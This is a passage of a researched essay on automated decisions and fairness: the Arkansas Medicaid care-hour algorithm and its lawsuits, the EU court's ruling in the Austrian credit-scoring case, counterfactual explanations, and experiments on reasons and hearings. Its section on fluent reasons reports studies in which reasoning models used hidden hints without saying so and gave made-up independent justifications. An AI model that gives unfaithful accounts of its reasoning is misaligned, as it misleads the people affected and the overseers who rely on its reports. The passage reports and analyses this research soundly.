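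A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of people in the program, or about 4,000, had lost hours. Officials said many others had gained hours but gave no figures for the size of the gains or losses.

Some of the losses were mistakes even by the algorithm's own rules. Jacobs sued, and at the trial her lawyer asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had developed the algorithm, to sort her assessment into a group himself. He chose a different group from the software's. The state's software vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had harmed about 19% of beneficiaries, though he called the choice between versions marginal rather than an error. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave incorrect results for hundreds of people, mostly too few hours.

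The department had not noticed either problem. The official in charge of the program and senior members of his staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

### A visitor who can't add hours

In 2016, an assessor told Dobbs that she would get 32 hours. Dobbs pleaded that it wasn't enough. The assessor could listen and sympathize, but she had no way to add hours. Nurses told people, "It's not me; it's the computer," according to Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who ran the Arkansas cases.

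The nurses still had some influence because they chose the scores. A nurse who pitied someone could enter a 4 where a stricter colleague would enter a 3. Legal Aid warned its clients about the opposite problem, that nurses sometimes rushed or recorded people as more capable than they were. But the nurses did not know how the algorithm used the scores, so even a nurse willing to adjust a score could not tell which score would help.

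They lost discretion, the authority to choose between outcomes by one's own judgment where the rules leave the choice open. Mercy is treating someone less harshly than the rules or the facts would justify, out of concern for them. A decision-maker usually needs discretion to show mercy, but most discretion doesn't involve mercy. A nurse who gave Ledgerwood 56 hours because he can't dress or eat alone was estimating what he needed. Adding three more because his mother looked exhausted would have been closer to mercy.

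Sympathy can improve both kinds of decision. A nurse who cares how someone will get through the day may ask about things that aren't on the form, and may want to stretch a limit. Neither helps much if she can't change the result. People who lost hours described going without food, lying in soiled clothing and facing a higher risk of falls, according to a summary of their lawsuit by the legal database Midpage (2017). A kind letter from a chatbot might have made them feel understood, but they would still have needed a caregiver's help.

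### How the lawsuits ended

In November 2016, a federal judge ruled in Jacobs' case that the state had not properly told her why her hours had fallen. He ordered it to restore them until it explained the specific reasons in writing. The courts never decided how many hours anyone should have. The state restored Dobbs' hours after the ruling, cut them again once it had rewritten its notices, and restored them again while she was appealing. De Liban said that at one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

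Seven people then sued in state court, arguing that the department had not properly announced the new method before adopting it. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), they said their hours had fallen by 43% on average, and the state supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting them. On May 14, 2018, the trial judge barred the algorithm for everyone in the program until the department adopted it properly, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*.

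The department did so, with public comments and five hearings, and the judge lifted his ban that October, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. In January 2019 the state moved to a different tool anyway, which also used an algorithm. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' side, the new tool classified 30% of the people in the program as ineligible for any care.

Three of them sued because the state had reduced or stopped their services without waiting for their appeals. The state conceded that this had happened but called it a mistake. In *Elder v. Gillespie*, Chief Judge Smith (2022) wrote for a federal appeals court that the case could go ahead because people have a clearly established right to adequate notice of a cut. The state settled in 2023 and paid each of the three $120,000, as Albarado (2023) reported in *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program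 improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*. It also agreed to give people better notice and to fix its appeals process.

These were real gains, but none of the rulings required the state to let nurses set hours again. De Liban argued that the state could have done so at any time. The department replied that federal officials had approved the program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool.

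### Excuses that don't improve a forecast

Nobody blamed the people in Arkansas for anything. But decisions such as those on loans, bail and parole depend partly on how someone has behaved, and a sympathetic listener may hear an excuse for that behaviour. In *The Empathy Gap* (2022), D'Cruz, Kidder and Varshney argue that forecasting software is bound to treat excuses wrongly, however accurate its forecasts become.

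Their example is a woman who wrote to the *Guardian*'s advice column in 2020 under the initials GH. In 2016, while she was in an abusive relationship and had no money of her own, she missed three payments on a student overdraft, and her bank recorded a default. She left, found out about the default, and repaid the debt at £60 a month. Years later, the default still kept her credit score too low for her to buy a home.

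D'Cruz and colleagues grant that a better model might find that people who default during an abusive relationship are good credit risks afterwards. But it would factor in the abuse only because doing so improved the forecast. It might also find that people in Tottenham repay more reliably when Spurs, the local football team, are winning. Abuse excuses a missed payment in a way that a Spurs loss does not, regardless of which is the better predictor.

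The same point can be made with two borrowers who have both missed payments $m$, one because of abuse $a$ and the other through carelessness $c$. Suppose that 70% of people in each position repay their next loan, so that

$$P(\text{repays}\mid m,a)=P(\text{repays}\mid m,c)=0.7.$$

Knowing the reason then doesn't improve the forecast, so a model that engineers score only on accuracy can ignore it. But someone judging whether the borrowers are trustworthy has to consider the reason, because the careless borrower let the bank down, while GH could not have paid.

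A person can also keep a promise without being trustworthy. D'Cruz and colleagues imagine a friend who has promised a lift from the airport and remembers only because a radio story mentions airports. He keeps his promise, but he isn't reliable. A friend who fails to turn up because his partner has had a severe allergic reaction may be entirely reliable. Telling the two apart requires knowing their reasons, and D'Cruz and colleagues think people grasp such reasons by imagining themselves in the other person's position. They want a human who can do this to take part whenever a decision amounts to judging whether someone is trustworthy.

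A lender could reply that it isn't judging anyone's character. If 30 of every 100 borrowers like GH will default again, their excuses won't bring the money back, and other borrowers may have to cover the loss. D'Cruz and colleagues answer that people inevitably take "too risky" as a verdict on their character, and that distrust can make people less trustworthy. This is a good reason to word refusals carefully, and perhaps to take a chance on some borrowers, but it doesn't show that a lender who refuses both borrowers has misjudged either. The argument is stronger when the decision is about blame, as when a university decides whether a student cheated.

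It also relies on a claim D'Cruz and colleagues made in 2022, that no existing system could recognise a moral excuse. This is no longer true, since a current chatbot can read GH's letter and explain why the abuse excuses her. The chatbot may have learned this from human writing without being able to imagine her position, but her record can still be corrected if it picks out the same excuses as a sympathetic person would. Better answers from the chatbot would not settle the remaining claim, that GH deserves to have someone actually understand her.

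D'Cruz and colleagues also consider a rule that would remove defaults from the records of people with a documented history of domestic abuse. They point out that someone with moral judgment would have to decide to add the rule, but that person could decide once, for everybody. It doesn't follow that each applicant needs a sympathetic person to review her case, unless she has an excuse that the rule's author didn't foresee.

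### Asking for an exception

Members of the public seem to want someone who can make exceptions. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues ran five three-hour workshops of 12 people each in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2019. After an introduction to AI, the participants discussed invented cases about diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and policing. For each case they compared three systems, some more accurate and others easier to understand or challenge.

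People often saw AI as quick and consistent but rigid. They wanted humans to show leniency after a catastrophe, consider extenuating circumstances, and sometimes just give them a chance to prove themselves. One American described a child falling out of a tree and leaving the family with huge medical bills, which would change how they handled all their other debts. A British participant who had worked in social housing was happy for a chatbot to explain how to pay the rent, but thought a tenant who says "I can't pay my rent because ..." should always get a human.

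Woodruff and colleagues call this negotiability. A tenant who negotiates accepts that the landlord has the right figures and has applied the policy correctly, but asks the landlord to go beyond the policy in her case. Most appeals are for correcting errors, which wouldn't give her what she wants.

The workshops can't show how common these wishes are, because only 60 people took part and the cases they discussed were imaginary. The workshops also took place before most people had used a chatbot that could discuss their circumstances, so the participants' view of AI as rigid may have softened since. Nor did participants want negotiation in every case. When they discussed a stroke, one Finn remarked that a good explanation is little consolation "if you're already in a casket," and many put accuracy first.

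### The case against discretion

The participants' examples show what can go wrong. One American missed the Old West bank manager who would say, "I trust you, I know your family," and make the loan. A newcomer, or anyone from a family the manager despised, would presumably have had a harder time getting one, and the manager would never have had to admit why. Others had phoned a credit card company at 11 and again at 1 and received different answers, which helps people who have the time and confidence to call twice.

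Some people are also better than others at pleading their case. Ledgerwood was active in local politics and had dealt with the department before. Jacobs had advanced dementia and could not argue for herself, so in a system that rewards good arguments, her hours would have depended on how well her son argued. Research also shows that people empathise more easily with members of their own group, as D'Cruz and colleagues acknowledge. They accept this risk because they think that judging an individual calls for close attention to that person, but close attention from a prejudiced official may be worse than none.

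Arkansas officials defended the algorithm by saying that the old system had invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions. People in the program replied that there was no evidence of this. The state kept so few figures that it is hard to tell whether the nurses had been unfair, generous or right. The algorithm may not have been much more consistent than the nurses, since it still relied on their scores. De Liban said he found people whose scores changed wildly from one assessment to the next while their condition stayed the same, but Fries said studies suggest this is rare.

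American courts also distrust unguided discretion. Brown and colleagues explain that officials deciding on benefits must apply written standards consistently, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a decision was fair. Software can also fall short of this requirement. Idaho used only 733 records, from an already small set of 3,512, to build a tool that set budgets for disabled people's care. A federal judge found the results so unreliable that they were unconstitutional.

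### Building exceptions into the system

One remedy is a hardship rule, which tells officials in advance when to depart from the standard result. Under Idaho's rule, managers could raise a budget calculated by software if a person's "health and safety" required it. But the state never defined the phrase, and according to Brown and colleagues the result was significant cuts and long, difficult appeals. A vague exception like this restores discretion, but the managers who exercise it may never have met the person. A precise exception, such as extra hours for anyone on a ventilator, is easier to claim but covers only the hardships it lists.

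Another remedy is an override budget, a reserve of hours that assessors can hand out by their own judgment. Fries said that he advises states to give people some room to adjust his algorithm's results, and that Arkansas didn't follow this advice. Suppose a program serves 8,000 people with an average of 30 hours a week each, or 240,000 hours a week. Holding back 3% would give assessors 7,200 hours a week, enough to give 720 people ten more hours each. Standard allotments would be an average of 54 minutes a week shorter.

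With a reserve, the state can afford some mercy and limit favouritism. If nurses had to record a reason for each override, the state could check whether some nurses, districts or racial groups got far more than others. Grove and Meehl's doubt about experts who overrule formulas applies only partly here, because they were asking who forecasts better. A nurse who adds hours may be correcting a misleading score, or may simply think that a family has endured enough. The state would still need to check afterwards whether the extra hours went to people who needed them.

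A language model could do some of this work. People could describe their circumstances in their own words, and the model could pick out facts that the form had missed, ask follow-up questions and recommend extra hours. Officials could test it for prejudice by changing only the name or dialect in a letter and checking whether the recommendation changes, which is hard to do with a nurse. But a model that reads letters can't see the state of someone's kitchen, and people with a lawyer or a persistent son would still send better letters. Like the assessor who visited Dobbs, the model might also have no power to add hours.

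Programs such as Medicaid will check people's eligibility more often from 2027, and states are giving some of that work to AI instead of government workers, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). People can already lose benefits they qualify for because of small discrepancies, such as slightly different incomes on two applications. Software that finds more discrepancies will do more harm than good if nobody, human or machine, has the authority to accept an innocent explanation.

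A rule written in advance, however it is built, can deal only with what its author thought of. The Arkansas assessment asked about foot problems, and De Liban found that one assessor had recorded none because the person was an amputee. The answer was accurate but misleading, and the form had no place to explain why. The state could add a question about amputations, and probably should, but only after someone had noticed the problem, and the next unusual case would involve something else. Anyone in the room with the power to change the hours could have taken the amputation into account immediately.

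Still, people shouldn't have to rely on mercy for things that a rule could give them. Under the old system, a person who couldn't eat without help had to hope for a kind nurse. If the law entitles her to an aide at mealtimes, she can demand one even from a nurse who dislikes her.

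## Giving reasons: a phone contract refused in Austria

People who don't expect an exception may still want to know why they were turned down. An Austrian woman spent years trying to find out why a mobile phone company would not give her a €10-a-month contract. The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, calls her CK in its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The phone company had relied on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a firm that sells credit assessments and whose software had rated CK as not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about how the software had reached this result. The firm had already told her that it calculated her score by giving certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect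 and didn't have to tell her more.

In October 2019 a federal court found that this did not let CK understand her score. The ruling became final, and the City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it. The city decided that the firm had already done enough, although the firm had told her nothing more since the ruling. CK then sued the city.

The Viennese court that heard this case noticed that what the firm had told CK didn't fit the refusal. The information she received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good. Yet the phone company had turned her down because the same firm's assessment implied that she couldn't be relied on for €10 a month. The firm had probably not explained the assessment that led to the refusal. Its explanation may therefore not have been faithful, meaning that it may not have reported what actually produced the decision.

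The court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert said the firm should hand over the data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex, along with the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the cut-off points between values. The firm should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. In 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice how much of this disclosure was required by EU law.

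### What the Court required

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The firm therefore can't satisfy CK by describing a method it didn't use. It also has to explain why the result behind the refusal differed from the one it gave her.

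The Court reasoned that people who don't understand the reasons for an automated decision can't make much use of their GDPR rights to give their point of view on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. An explanation must therefore be concise and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation is enough, so the firm could not have met its duty just by sending CK the formula that the expert had asked for. But the firm can't refuse to explain the decision because its software is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

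The firm also can't refuse to explain its decision just by citing a trade secret. If it thinks an explanation would reveal one, or would expose other people's data, it has to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law had a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow this.

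As the expert's list illustrates, an explanation short enough for CK to understand will rarely contain enough for her to check it, and one she could check would contain a formula and a year of other people's scores. Under this arrangement, a judge with an expert can do the checking for her, although few people will go to court over €10 a month. The national court has to settle the dispute, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the case. The judges in Luxembourg did not decide whether CK should get her contract or whether the firm had now told her enough.

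Austrian judges have since limited the right. A man had asked a credit agency to explain his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. A lower court ordered the agency to answer because companies that buy such scores may use them to refuse customers. Austria's highest administrative court overturned that order in June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). It ruled that the possibility of a refusal doesn't entitle someone to an explanation. The lower court had not established that anyone had actually made a decision about the man, or that the score had played a decisive part in it.

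### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a second right. When an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, admitting students, allocating public benefits and judging creditworthiness.

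In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call this the only right in the Act that, strictly speaking, belongs to the people affected by AI. They think it reaches somewhat further than the GDPR because it can cover decisions a person makes based on a system's output. But they think much of the need for it had disappeared by the time it became law. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice had already ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

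As of December 2026, the right has little practical effect. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the Act. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponed rules include the ones that classify systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date did not change, but a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 and that it therefore has nothing to explain.

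Under the amended Act, the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps its old scoring software unchanged might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. For now, someone in CK's position has to rely on the GDPR.

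### Three things called an explanation

Suppose CK asks the firm why it turned her down. The firm could describe how its system works, for example by saying that it combines her age, address and payment record into a score. It could tell her what would have changed the result, such as living longer at the same address. Or it could try to justify the result by arguing that people who move often are less likely to pay, and that it is fair to hold this against her.

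Lawyers often separate the last of these from the others. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) notes that an explanation identifies the factors that led to a decision, while a justification also shows why the decision was right and just. Courts usually expect officials to give both. A tax office that refuses a deduction has to cite the rule and show that it applies, and the taxpayer can look up the rule and argue about it.

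The judgment in CK's case gives her less than that. The firm has to describe the procedure it used, and it may be able to do so by saying what would have changed the result. It does not have to persuade her that the procedure is a sensible way to decide who gets a phone contract. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, may forbid particular factors, but a firm can comply with all of them and still use a rule that most people would find arbitrary.

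### Finding the smallest change

The Court's suggestion resembles an idea that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in their 2017 paper *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change in the facts that would have changed the decision. They thought this could help people contest a decision or do better next time, without anyone having to understand how a complicated model works and without the company having to publish the model.

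A computer can find one by searching for an imaginary applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the result she wanted. It looks for the file $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

$x$ is the real applicant's file and $x'$ is the imaginary one. The model is $f$, so $f(x')$ is the imaginary file's score. The score needed for approval is $y'$. The squared term is zero when the imaginary file scores exactly $y'$ and grows as its score moves further from $y'$. The distance $d(x,x')$ measures how much the two files differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much the squared term counts relative to that distance.

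As an example, take a lender that scores applicants by

$$z = -4 + 0.05\cdot\text{income} + 0.5\cdot\text{years at address} - \text{missed payments},$$

with income in thousands of euros, and approves anyone with $z \ge 0$. This rule is interpretable, which means that a person can follow its route from facts to outcome. An applicant earns €50,000, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is $-4 + 2.5 + 1 - 1 = -1.5$, so the lender turns her down.

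Any of three changes would have brought her score to exactly zero: an income of €80,000, five years at her address, or no missed payment and an income of €60,000. All three make the squared term zero, so distance alone determines which one the search returns.

But there is no natural way to compare €30,000 with three years at an address. Someone has to decide how much of each counts as one unit of distance and then add up the changes in those units. Wachter and her co-authors suggest dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies from person to person, which at least ties the choice to data. The table shows how different units affect the three answers, with one missed payment always counting as one unit.

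| One unit of distance equals | Income of €80,000 | Five years at address | No missed payment, income of €60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 or 3 years | 2.00 | **1.00** | 1.67 |
| €15,000 or 1 year | 2.00 | 3.00 | **1.67** |
| €30,000 or 2 years | **1.00** | 1.50 | 1.33 |

Each row has a different winner, in bold, although the applicant, the lender's rule and the refusal are the same. In each row the winner also beats every other combination of changes that would reach zero. A letter that says "you would have been approved if you had lived at your address for five years" is true, but so are the other two letters the lender could have sent.

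The result also depends on $\lambda$. Using the units in the first row and $\lambda = 1$, the search stops at a score of about $-0.33$, because getting closer to zero would add more distance than it would take off the squared term. If the applicant followed the advice, the lender would turn her down again. With $\lambda = 100$, the search stops at about $-0.003$. In practice, programmers raise $\lambda$ until the shortfall is negligible, or require the imaginary applicant to pass.

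The three letters would not be equally useful to her. She can wait three more years at her address, though waiting would hurt her if she needs the loan now. She probably can't raise her income by 60%. She can't undo a missed payment either, but if the record is wrong, only that letter would lead her to challenge it. A lender should choose its distance based on whether it wants to help people reapply or help them find mistakes, or else send several counterfactuals at once.

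A lender can also choose which explanation to give in order to hide discrimination. Suppose its formula took points off for being a woman. The nearest change might then be "if you were a man", but the lender could treat sex as something that can't vary, and the search would never return that answer. The applicant would receive a true statement about her income and learn nothing about the discrimination. The expert in Vienna wanted the full list of inputs and the value for each, which would have revealed it.

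None of the three letters gives her a reason to accept the rule, because none explains why half a point should depend on a year at the same address. She could know exactly which change would have got her the loan and still not know whether the lender had treated her fairly. The lender might have good evidence that people who stay at one address are more likely to repay. Even so, the rule would count against a woman who had moved to escape a violent partner, and someone would have to justify that.

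### What reasons do for people's sense of fairness

Even so, people think a decision is fairer when it comes with reasons. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) report an experiment they ran at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods with 4,250 people chosen to resemble the German population. They tested whether reasons would reduce the fairness gap, the amount by which people rate a human's procedure as fairer than a machine's.

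Each participant read about three official decisions. An Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne asked to move to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother applied for a place at a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance, and a graduate in business psychology applied for a master's degree. Half of the participants saw letters with a human signature, and the other half saw unsigned letters with a sentence saying that the decision was entirely automated.

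The letters also came in five versions. In the daycare case, the barest version told the mother only that there was no place for her child. A second added that the authority allocates places under "the applicable regulations", without explaining them. A third described the general rule, which depends on the capacity of the centres she chose. The last two gave that rule and applied it to her case. One said that she got no offer because her chosen centres were full, and the other said that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

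Participants rated the fairness of both the decision and the treatment on seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added to this average, compared with the letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Added when a human decided | Added when a machine decided |
|---|---|---|
| Empty reference to regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
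| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Rule, and the cause in this case | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case helped most, and they helped the machine more than the human, so the fairness gap between them shrank. It was more than 0.47 points with each of the other letters, but 0.17 with a cause and 0.21 with a counterfactual. In the university case the gap almost vanished. In the daycare case it was still 0.26 with a cause and 0.36 with a counterfactual, smaller than with the other letters but too large for chance to explain.

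This result is better for machines than those of most experiments on sympathy, in which honestly labelling a message as machine-written reduced its benefit. One possible explanation is that people assume a human official has looked at the case even when the letter doesn't show it, but need evidence that a machine has. Henning and Langenbach didn't test this. Their individual letters were also longer and more informative than the others, so some of the benefit may have come from the amount of information rather than the attention to the case.

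Participants rated causes and counterfactuals about equally overall, but in the daycare case they clearly preferred the cause, whether a human or a machine had decided. The mother had asked for a centre within walking distance, so a letter telling her that she should have looked further away could sound like blame. A search for the smallest change can easily produce such advice, because the formula doesn't account for what a person has good reason not to change.

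### Empty reasons

Citing "applicable regulations" is an empty reason, because any public authority should be following the regulations anyway, but it still made decisions seem fairer. It raised perceived fairness about half as much as the real cause did when a human had decided, and about a quarter as much when a machine had. In the university case with a human official, people rated the empty reason about as highly as the individual reasons, and higher than the general rule.

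Henning and Langenbach modelled this letter partly on a well-known experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, published in 1978. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier, giving either no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the experimenter had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 94% with the real one and 93% with the empty one.

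With 20 pages, the empty reason no longer helped. Only 24% agreed, the same share as with no reason, compared with 42% for the real reason. Langer and her colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a reason without thinking when little is at stake, but pay attention to its content when the favour would inconvenience them.

If that is right, the German participants had little reason to question the explanation, since they lost nothing when an imaginary mother didn't get a daycare place. A real mother would probably read "applicable regulations" more critically. But many automated decisions are minor, and some recipients are too tired or too unsure of themselves to argue. An organisation that only wants fewer complaints could therefore avoid some of them with an explanation that gives no real reason.

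The participants also couldn't have known whether any of the letters was true. If the daycare centres had had places, and the software had rejected the mother because of a typing error, the letter about full centres would have looked just as fair. The experiment measured how reasons make people feel about a decision. Ratings of this kind can't detect the problem in CK's dispute, which began with a reason that didn't fit the facts.

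### Fluent reasons that may not be true

Large language models make this problem worse because they can write a specific, polite and plausible reason for almost any decision. A lender could give a model the applicant's file and ask it to explain the refusal. If the model has no access to the scoring rule, it will pick a fact from the file of the kind that usually leads to a refusal. In the example above, that would very likely be the missed payment. But without the missed payment, the applicant's score would have been $-0.5$, and the lender would still have refused her. She might spend months getting the payment removed from her record and then be refused again.

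The lender can avoid that mistake by calculating a counterfactual from its own rule and using the language model only to put it into plain words. The problem is harder when a language model makes the decision itself. When asked why, it predicts a likely answer, as it does with any text. The answer will resemble a human explanation, but it may not match the computation that led to the decision.

Researchers can test whether an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision by secretly influencing the decision and checking whether the explanation mentions the influence. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave multiple-choice questions to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer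 was A. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the models gave what looked like independent reasons for the answer. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning.

Later that year METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got a more encouraging result with harder hints. When a model could use a hint only by working through it at length, its written reasoning almost always showed that it had done so. This suggests that written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. A model can usually decide to refuse a phone contract without written reasoning, so it can turn an applicant down because of her postcode or foreign-sounding name, mention neither, and write several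 sensible sentences about her income.

Models also have trouble with the kind of explanation the Court of Justice recommended. In another 2025 study, Harry Mayne and colleagues asked language models to make predictions from simple tables of data and then to say what change in the data would have altered each prediction. The researchers could check each answer by making the change and asking for a new prediction. When the models could choose any change, they usually picked one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest change, they tended to pick one too small to alter the prediction.

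All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better, but the same method of checking works however good the model is. Suppose a lender drafts a letter telling an applicant that she would have succeeded with no missed payment. Before sending it, the lender can delete the missed payment from her file and run the decision again. It can also change facts that the letter leaves out, such as her name, to see whether they mattered. A language model may give different answers each time it is run on the same file, so the lender would have to repeat the test, but that is a small burden compared with the harm of a wrong explanation.

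### Whether giving reasons improves the decision

Even a perfectly faithful explanation might lack something that a human's reasons provide. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that the law requires reasons largely because having to give them affects how a person decides. An official who knows she will have to write down her reasons is likely to work more slowly and carefully. She may worry about what her colleagues or an appeal court will think. If she notices that her real reason is that she dislikes the applicant, she can't write that down, and looking for a better reason may lead her to a different decision.

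None of this happens to a scoring formula, which gives CK the same score whether or not anyone will ask about it later. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues describe four purposes that reasons serve in law. Giving reasons leads to better and more just decisions, helps people challenge decisions, shows respect for both sides as people who act for reasons, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. They argue that machine explanations fail at or are unsuited to all of these purposes except the last.

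They find this exception worrying. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept a decision without making the decision better, it mainly serves whoever is deciding. They think that language models, which can write persuasively for any reader, increase the risk of manipulation, and that a right to an explanation could sometimes harm people more than it helps them. The German experiment gives them some support, since an uninformative sentence about "applicable regulations" made automated decisions look fairer.

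The argument is convincing about the formula but leaves out the people who design it. Credit agencies choose which data to collect and which factors to count. If a firm has to tell every refused applicant that her address counted against her, and expects some of them to go to court or to a newspaper, it may drop the factor or at least look for evidence that it works. The duty to explain then puts pressure on staff when they build the system, much as it does on the official when she writes a letter. How much pressure depends on whether the explanations have to be faithful, because a firm that can make up acceptable reasons afterwards has no need to change its formula.

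CK's case also counts against the claim that machine explanations don't help people challenge decisions. The firm's account of her score was thin and apparently wrong, but it contradicted the refusal, which gave her grounds to challenge it in court. If the phone company had told her nothing, the refusal would have been harder to fight. She still needed a lawyer, an expert and several courts to make use of the explanation.

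### Whether people meet the same standard

Human explanations are often wrong too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they gave sincere reasons that didn't explain their choice. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it.

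In a 2019 paper on transparency, John Zerilli and three co-authors used findings of this kind to argue that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. A judge explains a sentence by giving the considerations that she thinks support it. Nobody asks her what happened in her brain when she chose it, and no one can verify that those considerations were what moved her. If that is acceptable from a judge, they argue, it is unreasonable to insist that an algorithm's inner workings be disclosed before anyone may rely on it. They think an explanation at the level of ordinary reasons should be enough for both.

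This is a good reply to anyone who wants every applicant to receive a full technical description, which the Court of Justice didn't ask for. It is less persuasive as a defence of false reasons. Loan officers sometimes deceive themselves about why they refused someone, but that is a reason to check up on them, and it doesn't make it any better for a machine to give the next applicant false reasons.

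There are also fair reasons to ask more of a machine than of a person. A lender can rerun its software with one fact changed, which it can't do with a loan officer. One formula may assess everyone in a country who applies for a phone contract, so a single bad factor does far more damage than one official's prejudice.

People have one advantage, which is that the reasons they give can constrain their later decisions, even if those reasons weren't what moved them the first time. When a loan officer says she refused someone because of a missed payment, she commits herself to a standard. If she approves the next applicant with the same record, the first can ask what the difference was, and she will have to find one or admit that she was unfair. A language model that has given the same reason may treat the next applicant quite differently, and it will have no memory of the reason it gave.

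A company could take on that commitment itself. The lender in the example could promise to approve the applicant if she stays at her address for three more years and nothing else in her file gets worse, even if it replaces its scoring software in the meantime. It would then have a financial reason to make sure its explanations are true before sending them. Neither the GDPR judgment nor Article 86 requires such a promise, and a lender might reasonably refuse to make one three years ahead, because interest rates and the rest of its business could change a lot in that time. But it could promise to honour the explanation for, say, six months, long enough for an applicant to correct a mistake in her record.

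## Being heard: experiments with AI judges and an AI arbitrator

Unlike an explanation, which usually comes after a decision, a hearing takes place while the person affected can still change the result by pointing out a mistake or adding a fact. People also value being heard when it doesn't change the result.

In an experiment published in 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a task and set them a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter settled on the target. Others could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to make a difference, and the rest had no say. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

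A chance to influence the result can't explain why the late speakers were happier than those who didn't speak. The usual explanation is that the person in charge shows respect by listening, which treats the speaker as a member of the group whose view counts. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly thinks that a court that hears someone treats her as having her own view about how the law applies to her situation.

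Giving people a chance to speak only works if they believe that someone is really listening. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) cites research in which hearings conveyed respect only if they felt meaningful. In one 2002 study, speaking up made a procedure seem less fair to people who had little hope of influencing it.

If people benefit from a hearing mainly because another person gives them attention, a hearing before a machine should do little to make them feel fairly treated.

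### John Smith loses three cases

In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested this on a sample of 1,710 Americans that matched the population in age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one of three stories about a 25-year-old called John Smith.

In one scenario, John buys a $2,500 camera online, finds what he thinks is a smudge on the lens, and takes the seller to arbitration for a refund. In another, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. He is his family's only earner and asks for bail while he awaits trial. In the third, he robs a bank and waves a gun at a teller, who has a heart attack and dies. He pleads guilty to manslaughter, which carries five to 15 years in prison, and asks for a lighter sentence. John loses all three cases, getting no refund, no bail, and the full 15 years.

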